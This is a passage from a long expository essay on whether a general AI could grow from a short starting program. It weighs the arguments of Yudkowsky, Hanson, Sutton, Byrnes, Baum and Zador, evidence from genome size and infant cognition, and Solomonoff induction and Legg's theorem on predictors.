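In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky made the more practical claim that intelligence is "mostly about architecture" (quoted in Issawiki's *Architecture*). He counted some knowledge as architecture, such as knowing to look for causes in one's surroundings, and thought that architecture came mostly from deep insights. His example of such an insight was the Bayesian network, a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached.

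*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange along with a live debate from 2011, in which Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights of that size. He was sure that the number was neither one nor a thousand, and thought it was probably below a hundred, though he admitted that this was more intuition than calculation.

Yudkowsky's best evidence was a comparison between chimpanzees and people. Chimpanzees know some things that people don't, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a branch, but people are ahead of them in every branch of science. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human brains, though some are smaller. Yudkowsky concluded that a fairly small difference in architecture lets people produce in hours the sort of content that used to take evolution millions of years.

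Hanson granted that something had set humans apart, but he credited most of their present power to the culture they had built up since. He expected the rest of us to outcompete a group of people who were given better brains but left isolated in a forest. He compared a mind to a city. Few people would move to a better-designed New York built in the desert, because a city's strength comes from lots of people doing lots of specific things. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson added that studies of innovation trace most of its value to many small improvements, one of his reasons for thinking powerful architectural insights are rare.

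Issawiki notes that people can confuse the program that does the learning with the model it produces. The program can be simple even when the model is full of messy detail. Hanson's city describes the finished model well, but to refute the small core he would also have to show that there is no general trick for acquiring the detail, and how much adults know doesn't show that. The people in his forest are also cut off from everyone else's culture, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a machine that takes any content it needs from the internet. Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example shows that architecture matters, but not how many bits it takes to write down.

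### A universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell separates the two levels in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. His machine starts with a prior over possible models or programs, a utility function that scores outcomes, and a learning algorithm. The space for learned programs is almost all noise at first. With each new observation, the learning algorithm uses some computation to shift weight towards programs that are likely to score well, and the current weighting controls what the machine does.

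Cannell expects the prior to be extremely small in bits compared with the learned model, so the starting program would supply only a tiny fraction of the adult's world model. He admits that a designer could build any amount of innate skill into the prior, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee a small one. He also requires that the machine continually improve its own learning process. The deep-learning systems he cites in support mostly kept the same learning rule throughout training, so they are better evidence for the small prior than for the self-improvement.

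He also opposes the view, popular in evolutionary psychology, that the mind is a collection of specialised modules that evolution designed for tasks such as recognising faces or choosing mates. He thinks the genome specifies the brain's learning and reward machinery, its rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that people learn the rest. A short genetic description can be enough for a large brain area. The main visual area has about 200 million neurons, but it can grow by repeating a simple pattern.

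Cannell describes a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than with normal visual cortex. Cannell also cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, which they process largely in "visual" cortex.

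These findings are hard to explain if each patch of cortex comes with its own fixed program. They suggest that one learning method can serve several senses. But the ferrets' cortex was already an excellent learner before the surgery, and the experiment doesn't show how long a description of that learner would be. Cannell also concedes that the same areas appear in the same places in everyone's brain, which seems to favour his opponents.

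### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), reached a similar conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he recounts that researchers kept building their own knowledge into their systems, and that general methods that could use more computation kept overtaking those systems. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go some twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play.

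In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and cylinders, but later abandoned them for neural networks. Sutton argues that this happens because researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the knowledge gets in the way of methods that would have kept improving.

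Sutton agrees with Lenat that the contents of a mind are endlessly complex. Lenat set out to write them down, but Sutton concludes that builders should give a machine only the methods for finding them.

The history is impressive, but it doesn't show that a nearly empty program is enough. Chess programmers still supplied the rules and a good deal of knowledge about which positions are strong. Sutton's lesson is also about the long run. He says building in knowledge always helps in the short term, so a seed AI with little time or an impatient rival might still be better off with it.

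### Learning from experience

Six years later, Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) extended the argument to systems that learn from human data. They argue that a machine won't find new theorems in human text, however much of it the machine imitates. They want agents to generate their own data by acting, because that data can improve as the agents do. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by working with a system that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

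Silver and Sutton's agents would learn over months or years, and their rewards would come from measurable effects in the world instead of a person's opinion of each action. A language tutor might learn from its pupil's exam results, and a climate agent from carbon dioxide levels. Users would state a goal, and a neural network would combine the relevant measurements into a reward. Silver and Sutton add that a machine trained only on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that it would have needed to test ideas against the world to get beyond such explanations.

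This is a good argument that experience can take a learner past its teachers, but it doesn't require the learner to start empty, and AlphaProof didn't. Proof is also unusually well suited to learning from experience, because the checker judges every attempt quickly and reliably, whereas an exam gives one mark a term. Turing's limit on what a teacher can convey through rewards applies to exams too, so the agent would have to learn mostly from what it observes between them.

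Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to try something closer to an empty start. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, describes the plan as reinforcement learning with no human data and no pretraining, the usual first phase of training on a large body of data. *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post, says the first funding round was reportedly around a billion dollars. If the plan works, it will support the case for a small core much more directly than AlphaProof does.

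### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks nobody has found the right learning method yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which large language models lack. He offers the human cortex as proof that such a core can exist. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. For readers who doubt this, he argues instead from the whole brain, whose design has to fit into a fairly small genome.

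A single brain design let humans invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes takes general intelligence to mean the ability to work out things one doesn't yet know. A person can learn to steer a new kind of robot with a few hours of practice, without anyone redesigning their brain. He expects a single AI design to be just as adaptable.

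He guesses that a human-level system could train from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. He doesn't defend this guess in the essay. He also thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it may need no more than thirty person-years of further research to become superintelligent.

Byrnes argues that simple ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time, so the fact that nobody has found such a valuable method doesn't show that none exists. People took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases, and nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. These examples make an undiscovered core more plausible, but only the brain gives a positive reason to think there is one.

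The brain proves that some physical system can learn in this general way, but that system may not be simple, because evolution may have packed many specific biases into it. Byrnes gives the example of children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language and create one together, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes takes this to show that brains do much more than imitate. A defender of the rich start could reply that the children must have been born with some of the grammar.

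### The problem of computation

A general method may exist but take far too much computation to run. The standard example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far and gives shorter programs more weight, an approach called Solomonoff induction. It uses this weighted mixture to predict the rewards of every possible course of action, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats the process after each new observation.

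The definition fits into a few lines and contains no facts about any particular world, but no computer can carry it out. Some of the programs never stop, and because of the halting problem, no general method can identify them. A reduced version that tried only programs of up to 400 bits, each with a time limit, would still have more than 10^120 programs to try at every step. Cannell, who treats AIXI as one formal version of his universal learning machine, calls it "dumb as a rock" in practice.

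Practical learners don't try every program. To train a neural network, a computer measures its error on some examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the changes and repeats. The computation for each example grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so training networks with billions of weights is feasible. However, this method doesn't guarantee finding the best program.

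Cannell also warns that practical learning machines are too complex to reduce to a few lines of mathematics. So the small-core view requires a program that is tiny compared with an adult's knowledge, though it may be much longer than the definition of AIXI. AIXI doesn't show whether such a program exists, because it achieves its generality by ignoring how much computation it would take to run.

### What the world has to provide

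All these arguments depend heavily on the learner's surroundings. The learner with twenty features needed only fifty examples because its world followed a rule that used just two of them. One method can work in many domains only if the domains have something in common. Neighbouring points in an image tend to be alike, and so do neighbouring moments in a sound, which may help explain why the ferrets' hearing cortex could process visual input.

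The world also has to be compressible, and some of it isn't. No learner can shorten a list of strangers' telephone numbers by finding a pattern in it. A learner has to receive such facts one by one, however good its method, so it needs plenty of data as well as a regular world.

A small general core also needs time to learn. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning systems mastered many simulated tasks but didn't extend that success to the real world, where problems are open-ended and there is no single precise score to learn from. Byrnes expects to compress the decades of a human upbringing into perhaps a couple of weeks, mainly by running much of the training in parallel. That could work for whatever a machine can learn from text or a simulator, but running more copies doesn't speed up learning that depends on slow physical processes, such as a crop that takes a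 season to ripen.

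## The third view: a short starting program that was costly to find

The newborn brain is the main evidence for the third view, that the seed is short but takes an enormous search to find. The human genome would roughly fill a compact disc, and evolution took billions of years to produce it.

### Baum's compact program

Eric Baum, the physicist who questioned Yudkowsky's idea of strong self-improvement, gave the fullest statement of this view in *What is Thought?* (2004). He argues that understanding the world means exploiting its compact underlying structure. A short program can handle many situations only if it reuses its parts, and a part is worth reusing only if it captures something real about the world.

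A short program that predicts many outcomes correctly is unlikely to have done so by luck. Suppose someone finds a 20-bit program that correctly predicts 100 yes-or-no outcomes. There are only about a million programs of that length, so if the outcomes were coin tosses, the chance that any of them would get all 100 right is below one in 10^24. The program has almost certainly captured a real pattern and will probably keep predicting well. A program of a few hundred bits could just list the 100 answers, so its success would not be evidence that it had found a pattern.

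Baum places the compact program in the DNA rather than the brain. He thinks learning is fast and almost automatic because the DNA restricts it to meaningful quantities. On this account, a child who learns a word mostly labels a module that already existed or that the genes made easy to build. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's observation that a person can take up a sport or go to medical school at forty but can't pick up a language the way a child does. Baum concludes that language learning is a special-purpose ability. His seed is therefore short, like the small core, but full of specific biases.

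Most of the work lies in finding such a program. Baum estimated that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long and guessed that about 10^35 creatures had lived during the evolution leading to human beings. If evolution had tried every possible program in order of length, one per creature, it would have reached only programs of about 116 bits. Baum then imagined a cleverer method that finds the best n-bit program after n^4 trials. For 80 million bits, that means about 4 × 10^31 trials, which is fewer than the number of creatures. The exponent is only a guess, however, and n^5 would mean 3 × 10^39 trials, far more than 10^35. Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, later used a figure of 10^44 creatures, which would be enough for either exponent.

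He also explained how evolution's method could have become so efficient. In a limb, only the bones follow a detailed plan. Muscle cells attach themselves to whatever bones are there, nerves grow towards muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that lack oxygen. A mutation that lengthens a bone can therefore produce a working longer limb without separate changes to the muscles, nerves or blood vessels. Once genomes had this kind of structure, each random change was much more likely to be useful.

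Baum tried a small search of his own. *Yes we think, but not like a machine does* (2004), a sceptical review by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, describes the task as stacking coloured blocks in a given order by moving one block at a time among three columns. In the first experiment, random programs competed, and the winners produced mixed and mutated offspring. After millions of generations, nothing intelligent had evolved.

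The second experiment gave a thousand small programs simulated money. They bid for the right to make the next move, and the program whose move solved the problem received a large payment. Programs that went bankrupt disappeared, and rich ones multiplied. After a few hundred thousand training examples, the surviving programs could together solve problems with hundreds of blocks.

The better method made the difference, but it relied on a function Baum had supplied, which counted how many blocks were already in the right place. When he tried Rubik's cube without such a function, the results were unimpressive. The amount of search needed therefore depends on the method and on what the searcher already knows, as well as on the program's length. A figure for how much search evolution needed doesn't directly apply to a human builder.

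### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador reached a similar position from animal behaviour. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), he observes that many animals have no time to learn. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and colts walk within hours. One image-question system had trained on more than ten million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question every second for a good part of a year to get as many. Zador concluded that most animal behaviour isn't learned and that the genome supplies wiring which makes the remaining learning fast, whereas most researchers concluded that animals must have a better learning algorithm.

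But the genome is too small to list that wiring. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which at 2 bits each hold 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes before compression. Zador assumes the brain has 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Specifying which neuron a connection goes to takes about 37 bits, so the whole list needs 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador rounds this up to six orders of magnitude. Even at one bit per connection, the list would be 16,000 times too large.

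The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. A complete list of those connections would take under 60,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million, so it has room to specify the whole circuit. A mammal's genome can only encode rules for growing a circuit, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours", and the individual connections have to be determined during development. Zador calls this compression of a circuit into rules the genomic bottleneck.

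He suspects the bottleneck helps. A rule that has to serve millions of neurons can't depend on details peculiar to one task, so it should suit new tasks too. He adds that some lungfish have genomes more than forty times the size of ours, which suggests that ours could have been larger if that had been useful. The lungfish is weak evidence. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, attributes most such differences in genome size to repetitive junk DNA, and notes that the pufferfish has less than a quarter of the zebrafish's DNA.

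Zador also describes evolution as an outer loop that adjusts the genome over generations, and learning as an inner loop that adjusts one brain over a lifetime. An artificial network that starts from random weights has to do the work of both, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for its training as "supervised learning". If he is right, it is unfair to call such a network a slow learner for needing more examples than a toddler, because evolution has already shaped the toddler's brain.

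Later researchers built the bottleneck into artificial networks. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, set out to explain how a simple genome can produce a complex circuit that works with minimal learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a deterministic version of the method, in which a small "genomic" network generates the connection strengths of a larger network that does the task. A stochastic version generates a probability distribution for each connection and draws the strength from it.

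*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to memory tasks. In one task, a network reads a stream of zeros and ones and has to report whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to some maximum. The network grows by adding a copy of its first module each time it passes 98 percent accuracy. The researchers either trained every connection between modules directly or trained a small generating network that computes each connection's strength from the identities of the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module.

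With modules of 80 neurons and a maximum n of 40, there are about 243,000 connections between modules. The generating network has only about 3,000 parameters, and that number hardly grows as the task gets longer. With smaller modules the saving was smaller, but the generated networks were more robust to random changes in their connections.

This shows that a short description can produce a large working circuit. It doesn't support the other half of the view, that such a description is hard to find, because ordinary training found this one without a vast search. The task made it easier to find, since each extra digit in the count needs almost the same wiring. A description of a mammal's brain would have to cover far less regular behaviour.

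### How much is inherited and how much is learned

The 775 megabytes is an upper limit on the useful part of the genome. Smith adapts an estimate from Baum's book, starting with about 23,000 genes that each code for a protein of about 300 amino acids. Writing out the proteins and doubling the total to allow for regulation gives about 60 million bits, close to Baum's 80 million.

Baum then lowered the estimate further, using an experiment in which about one in 10^11 random proteins could bind a particular molecule. If that rate holds for other functions, 37 bits are enough to specify a protein that does a given job, and the human total falls to 1.7 million bits, after Smith's correction of an arithmetical error. Smith warns that this extrapolates from a single experiment. The example also illustrates the third view on a small scale, since finding those 37 bits would require testing about a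 hundred billion proteins.

Estimates of how much people learn usually come from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. Smith recounts that Landauer asked people to guess missing words in a text. They guessed 48 percent correctly when the text was new and 63 percent when they had read it before. Landauer took log₂(63/48), or about 0.4 bits, as the amount remembered per word, which at normal reading speed came to 1.2 bits a second. He got 2.3 bits a second for pictures and settled on about 2 for experience in general.

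At 2 bits a second for 16 waking hours a day, a child stores

2 × 57,600 seconds × 4,748 days ≈ 547 million bits

by the age of thirteen, or about 68 megabytes. (One online estimate of 32 megabytes would fit a child who is awake for only seven and a half hours a day.) The calculation ignores forgetting. Smith also objects that the proportion of correct guesses is a poor measure of information, because it doesn't show how uncertain people were about the words they missed. His own rough figure is 5 bits a second, which gives 171 megabytes.

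Setting Landauer's 68 megabytes beside different estimates of the genome's useful content gives the inherited share of the total.

| Estimate of useful genetic information | Size | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|
| Baum's functional count, as corrected by Smith | 0.2 MB | 0.3% |
| Baum's main figure | 10 MB | 13% |
| Raj's figure | 50 MB | 42% |
| Every base pair | 775 MB | 92% |

So the same method can make a human seem to start out nearly blank or almost finished. The last row is certainly too high, since much of the genome concerns livers and bones or does nothing, and even the part that builds brains needn't describe the world. But Landauer's tests may miss most of what a brain stores, such as how to ride a bicycle. If all 10^14 synapses held one useful bit each, the learned total would be 12.5 million megabytes, and even the full genome would add less than one part in ten thousand. The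 size of the genome firmly limits how much a newborn can have inherited through its DNA, but it doesn't tell us what share of the total is inherited.

### The cell and the surroundings

Critics object that the genome leaves out whatever reads it, since a DNA sequence in a test tube doesn't grow a brain. A reviewer of Baum's *What Is Thought?* in *Metapsychology* similarly complained that Baum never explains what it means for a bias to be "in" an animal or its DNA.

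The reader of the genome is a decoder, so a description-length total must include its length too. Parts of it are small. The table that translates DNA triplets into amino acids has 64 entries with 21 possible values, so it takes fewer than 300 bits. Smith allows 5 bits for the starting concentration of each important chemical in the first cell, and gets between 160,000 and 2.1 million bits, or at most about a quarter of a megabyte. That estimate leaves out how the molecules are arranged in space and the chemical marks on the DNA. The womb adds hormones, nutrients and timing, and nobody has a good estimate of how much information they carry. But the mother's body grew from a genome of the same kind, so most of the information needed to make a womb is already counted.

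Chemistry also does a great deal that the genome doesn't have to describe. Proteins fold and cells push against one another without instructions. To run the human genome as a computer program, a builder would have to simulate all this. The laws involved may be short, but the computation would be infeasible today. So the genome shows that a general learner can have a short description if chemistry carries it out, but a version that runs efficiently on a computer could be much longer.

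One mutation in a fruit fly can produce a second pair of wings. Specifying a single changed letter in the fly's genome takes about 29 bits, but the instructions for building the wings are already in the rest of the genome, and the mutation only changes where they apply. Smith's estimate of the blueprint for human intelligence leaves out the same kind of information. He estimates 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on the model, but he counts only the two percent in which he takes humans to differ from apes, which would be useless without the rest of the animal.

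Development also depends on surroundings that stay the same from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2006 reply to Baum that a human raised in total darkness would end up blind. Human genes evolved where there was always light, so visual development came to depend on it. This doesn't mean that light contains an encrypted program for the visual cortex. A genome can therefore be shorter than the skills it reliably produces, but an engineer who copied it would also have to copy the conditions.

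### What newborns can do

Researchers can't learn what the inherited part contains from bit counts, so they raise animals under controlled conditions or test them as early as possible. Zador's clearest case is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. In this case the genome supplies a specific behaviour as well as a general ability to learn.

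For human infants, the main proposal is the theory of core knowledge, developed by Elizabeth Spelke and others, which holds that babies are born with expectations about objects, agents, number and space. Babies can't answer questions, so experimenters measure how long they look at an event, on the assumption that they look longer when it surprises them. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, then put a box behind it. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped at the box. In 1992 Karen Wynn hid one doll behind a screen, put a second one behind it as the babies watched, and lowered the screen. Five-month-olds looked longer if only one doll was there.

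Both results have a weakness. A five-month-old who is awake ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours in which to see that solid things don't pass through one another, and so may have learned it. The looking times may also have a simpler cause. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues found that babies looked longer at the full swing of the drawbridge even without first getting used to it, perhaps because it moved more.

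A well-known result about social judgement has fared worse. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that 26 of 28 infants aged six or ten months reached for a character that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. A later replication by 37 laboratories included 567 infants, and in its main condition about 49 percent chose the helper. If infants prefer helpers, the preference is much weaker or more fragile than the first study suggested.

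An experimenter can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which avoids the problem of prior experience. In 2013 Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a 60-degree range of angles. In their second week the chicks could recognise it from angles they had never seen. In 2009 Rosa Rugani and colleagues showed chicks a few days old two sets of small objects disappearing behind separate screens, and the chicks tended to walk to the screen that hid more.

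Wood's own group has since weakened the case for treating his result as strong evidence of an inborn concept of objects. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what a chick moving around in it would see. They used the recordings to train vision transformers, which have few built-in assumptions about space. The networks had no labels and learned by treating images close together in time as related. The trained networks solved the same recognition task as the chicks, so a learner can get this ability from very limited experience without starting with a concept of objects. The chick still needs an inborn inclination to stay near the first conspicuous moving thing and look at it. The experimenters' simulation supplied this behaviour for the networks.

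Research on faces supports the same conclusion. Zador cites evidence that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight, and that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth. But in 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the patches of cortex that normally specialise in them. These monkeys looked mostly at hands and did develop patches that respond to hands. A weak initial preference for faces may be enough to produce the face patches, since it makes an animal look at faces and the cortex then specialises in whatever it sees most.

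That would also fit the rewired ferrets, whose auditory cortex learned to process visual input, and Zador's remark that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring. He describes the inherited part as a scaffold. Rat pups form a map of places the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but each map comes from experience.

The deer mice show that a genome can specify more than a short starting program, but much of the cortex doesn't need that extra detail, as the ferrets show. For a seed AI, the evidence favours a general learner with a modest number of well-chosen biases, including some about where to look. Most of Marcus's ten innate elements could be among them, but the chick experiments suggest that some may come from experience.

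### Culture or firmware

Baum thinks that better nurturing, rather than the genome, explains most of the difference between people and chimpanzees. Language let people pass programs for thinking from one mind to another, and millions of people improved them over many generations. He told Yudkowsky in 2006 that even "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and want, may be partly a cultural product that people refined through fiction and bedtime stories.

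Yudkowsky conceded it was plausible that much of our mental software is cultural, and that a child who grew up in isolation might not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. But he used the example of a person raised in darkness to warn against concluding too much from this. The genes may rely on culture, as they rely on light, even if neither contains most of the design.

Yudkowsky's other example was Kanzi, a bonobo that learned to communicate with symbols. Kanzi picked up interesting parts of what he called the human operating system but could never have attended college. Yudkowsky argued that cultural instructions, like his words carved on a rock, do nothing without machinery to use them. He called the inherited machinery firmware and thought it provided most of the power. If culture held most of the critical complexity, he argued, some human cultures should seem more alien to us than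 bonobos do, which he found hard to imagine.

Kanzi shows that a human-like upbringing isn't sufficient, so the human genome must contribute something that the bonobo genome lacks. That contribution may be small. Yudkowsky himself estimated that evolution can store only about one bit per generation in the genome. If the human line separated from the chimpanzee line six million years ago and a generation lasts twenty years, that allows about 300,000 bits, or 37 kilobytes, which lies between Smith's two estimates for the human blueprint. These figures are very rough, but they are consistent with both men being right. A small change in firmware could have allowed culture to accumulate, and culture could then have supplied most of what adults can do. A machine can read the culture, so only the firmware would require an extensive search.

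### Is finding intelligence NP-hard?

Baum believed this search is hard in a technical sense. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Finding the shortest program that fits a body of data is typically this hard or harder. In 2008 Baum concluded that people couldn't write an intelligent program by hand, any more than they could solve other huge NP-hard problems by hand. He thought simulating evolution was hopeless too, because nobody has the computing power to simulate 10^44 creatures, each living in a world.

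Yudkowsky agreed that optimal intelligence is NP-hard and probably not computable at all, but he denied that this makes useful intelligence hard to find. If every solution were as hard as the optimal one, evolution's search of 10^44 creatures would have been far too small. Animals would have had no intelligence until evolution hit on the human brain by luck. Instead, evolution found a long series of improvements, each made by small changes to the last. If useful intelligence were that hard to find, the gaps between improvements should also have grown exponentially, and he saw no sign of that in our ancestry.

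He went too far when he said that improvements to NP-hard problems don't accumulate. Finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, yet programs come close to it by improving a poor route step by step. Baum can't infer from NP-hardness that good approximations are out of reach, and his own n^4 illustration assumes that evolution had a much faster method. Evolution's success doesn't show that the problem isn't NP-hard, but Yudkowsky only needs approximate solutions to keep getting better. He also passed on a caveat from Justin Corwin that evolution may have been working on the easy part of the problem, where large gains were still available.

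Evolution's record is at most a rough guide to how much search is needed to find the starting program. It shows that a blind process can succeed with about 10^44 trials, and an engineer may need far fewer, as Turing expected. But it could also make the search look too easy, because any creature that asks how long intelligence took to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve, no matter how many planets it failed to evolve on.

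Baum's own plan was to divide the search between people and computers. He argued that people can't see how their mental modules work, but can name them and give examples of what they do. A computer could then search for each module separately. Finding a 60-bit program in one piece can take 2^60 trials, about a billion billion, while finding six 10-bit modules separately takes at most 6 × 2^10, or 6,144. This works only if someone can test each module alone. If the parts of a mind are useless until they are all together, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2002 by comparing them to bodily organs, most of the reduction in trials disappears.

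## What the mathematics of prediction proves about small learners

The mathematics of prediction has exact definitions of how much a learner starts with and how much it has to learn, whereas genomes and newborns give only rough figures for both. In the simplest setting, a learner receives a string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to predict the next digit. The digits can stand for almost anything. To test a machine on handwriting, for example, someone can encode a series of pictures, each followed by the correct letter, and stop after a picture so that the machine has to predict its letter.

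### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to make such predictions, which Marcus Hutter later used in AIXI. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain it by imagining a computer that runs random programs, with a coin toss for each digit of the program. A particular 10-bit program turns up with probability 1/1,024, and an 11-bit one with half that. The probability that the computer's output begins with a given string x is

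M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

leaving out programs that only add unused digits to a shorter one. To predict what follows x, the learner compares M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1. In effect, every program that fits the data so far gets a vote, and shorter programs get bigger votes.

This learner makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence runs, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true sequence. All the programs together start with a weight of at most 1, and the shortest program for the true sequence has at least 2^−K of it. Whenever the learner predicts the wrong digit, the programs that predicted that digit had at least as much weight as those that predicted the right one, and they all drop out. After m mistakes, at most 2^−m of the weight is left. The shortest program for the true sequence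 never drops out, so the remaining weight can't fall below 2^−K, and m can't exceed K.

Rathmanner and Hutter give the matching bound for a learner that states probabilities. At each step, take the amount by which the probability it gave to the correct digit fell short of 1. Over the whole infinite sequence, these shortfalls add up to at most

K × ln 2, or about 0.69 K.

For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 693. If the environment is partly random, the squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones have a similar bound, with the same factor of ln 2 and an added constant.

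### What built-in knowledge is worth

The bound shows how much built-in knowledge could help. Suppose a complete description of the environment takes 1,000,000 bits. A learner with no relevant knowledge has a total error of at most about 693,000. If built-in knowledge shortens the remaining description to 100,000 bits, the limit falls to 69,300, and if only 1,000 bits remain, it falls to 693. Each useful bit built in lowers the limit by about 0.69, or by one mistake if the learner has to make a definite guess each time.

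The limit falls in proportion to the share of the world model that the starting program supplies, so a program that supplies 40 percent of the model lowers the limit by 40 percent. There is no threshold below which learning fails to start, and an ignorant learner doesn't learn disproportionately slowly, although Lenat expected it to. This is partly because the ideal learner has unlimited computation with which to consider every possible explanation, which no real machine has.

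Only useful bits of built-in knowledge help the ideal learner, but irrelevant knowledge does little harm because the learner can ignore it. Rathmanner and Hutter add that putting the knowledge at the start of the data, as if the learner had observed it, gives nearly the same results as building it in.

In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) relate the bound to teaching by pointing out that a learner working alone has a total error no greater than the number of bits a teacher would need to tell it the truth. But their guarantee is exponentially weaker for a learner that relies only on its best current hypothesis. For example, a learner might face about a million equally plausible rules, each 20 bits long, of which one is true. If it predicts by majority vote among the remaining rules, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes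 at most 20 mistakes. If it follows one rule until that rule fails, each mistake may eliminate only one rule, so in the worst case it makes about a million mistakes. Each built-in bit halves that worst case. A learner of this second kind often makes far fewer mistakes, but built-in knowledge could still help a crude learner far more than an ideal one.

A builder could also hide knowledge in the programming language. M depends on which universal computer runs the programs, and someone could design one on which a single instruction produces a detailed map of the Earth. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that this choice matters only for short sequences, because its effect on the predictions fades as data accumulates. Still, a fair measure of a seed's length must include any knowledge in its language, just as a measure of the genome must include whatever reads it.

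### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's method can't run on any computer, because of the halting problem. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that no program that does run can be both simple and nearly as general.

Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of digits and always returns a guess at the next digit. It can learn to predict an infinite sequence if it gets every digit right from some point on. It may use unlimited time, memory and data, and nobody has to know when it has made its last mistake.

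On this definition, a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 can learn a sequence that begins with a billion random digits and continues with zeros forever. Every computable sequence has at least one predictor that learns it, since a program that generates the sequence can compute the next digit.

But no predictor can learn them all. For any predictor p, a second program can run p on the digits printed so far, starting with none, print the opposite of p's prediction, and repeat. For example, if p first predicts 0 and then always repeats the last digit it saw, the second program prints 101010… and p is wrong every time. Mathematicians call this a diagonal construction. The second program consists of p and a few lines that reverse its predictions, so the sequence it prints is at most slightly more complex than p. Making p's predictions random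 doesn't help, because the second program can print whichever digit p is less likely to predict.

Legg's main theorem follows quickly. Suppose p can learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits. The sequence that defeats p can't be one of these, so its description is longer than n bits. But it is also at most slightly longer than p's description. So

K(p) > n − a constant.

Legg also shows that a predictor slightly longer than this, at about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits plus a constant, is enough. For n = 1,000,000, that is about 41 bits more than n, apart from the constant.

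The theorem applies to a predictor that can learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits could produce. A seed AI has to learn only one world, or perhaps a family of similar ones. The theorem therefore doesn't prove the rich-start view, because it doesn't show that a learner needs n bits to learn a single world whose description has n bits.

### What the n bits contain

In Legg's construction, the n bits encode h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print digits for ever. He builds h into the predictor.

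Once the predictor has seen k digits, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 digits. It then looks for a program whose first k digits match the observations, and predicts that program's next digit. With enough data, only the right sequence still matches.

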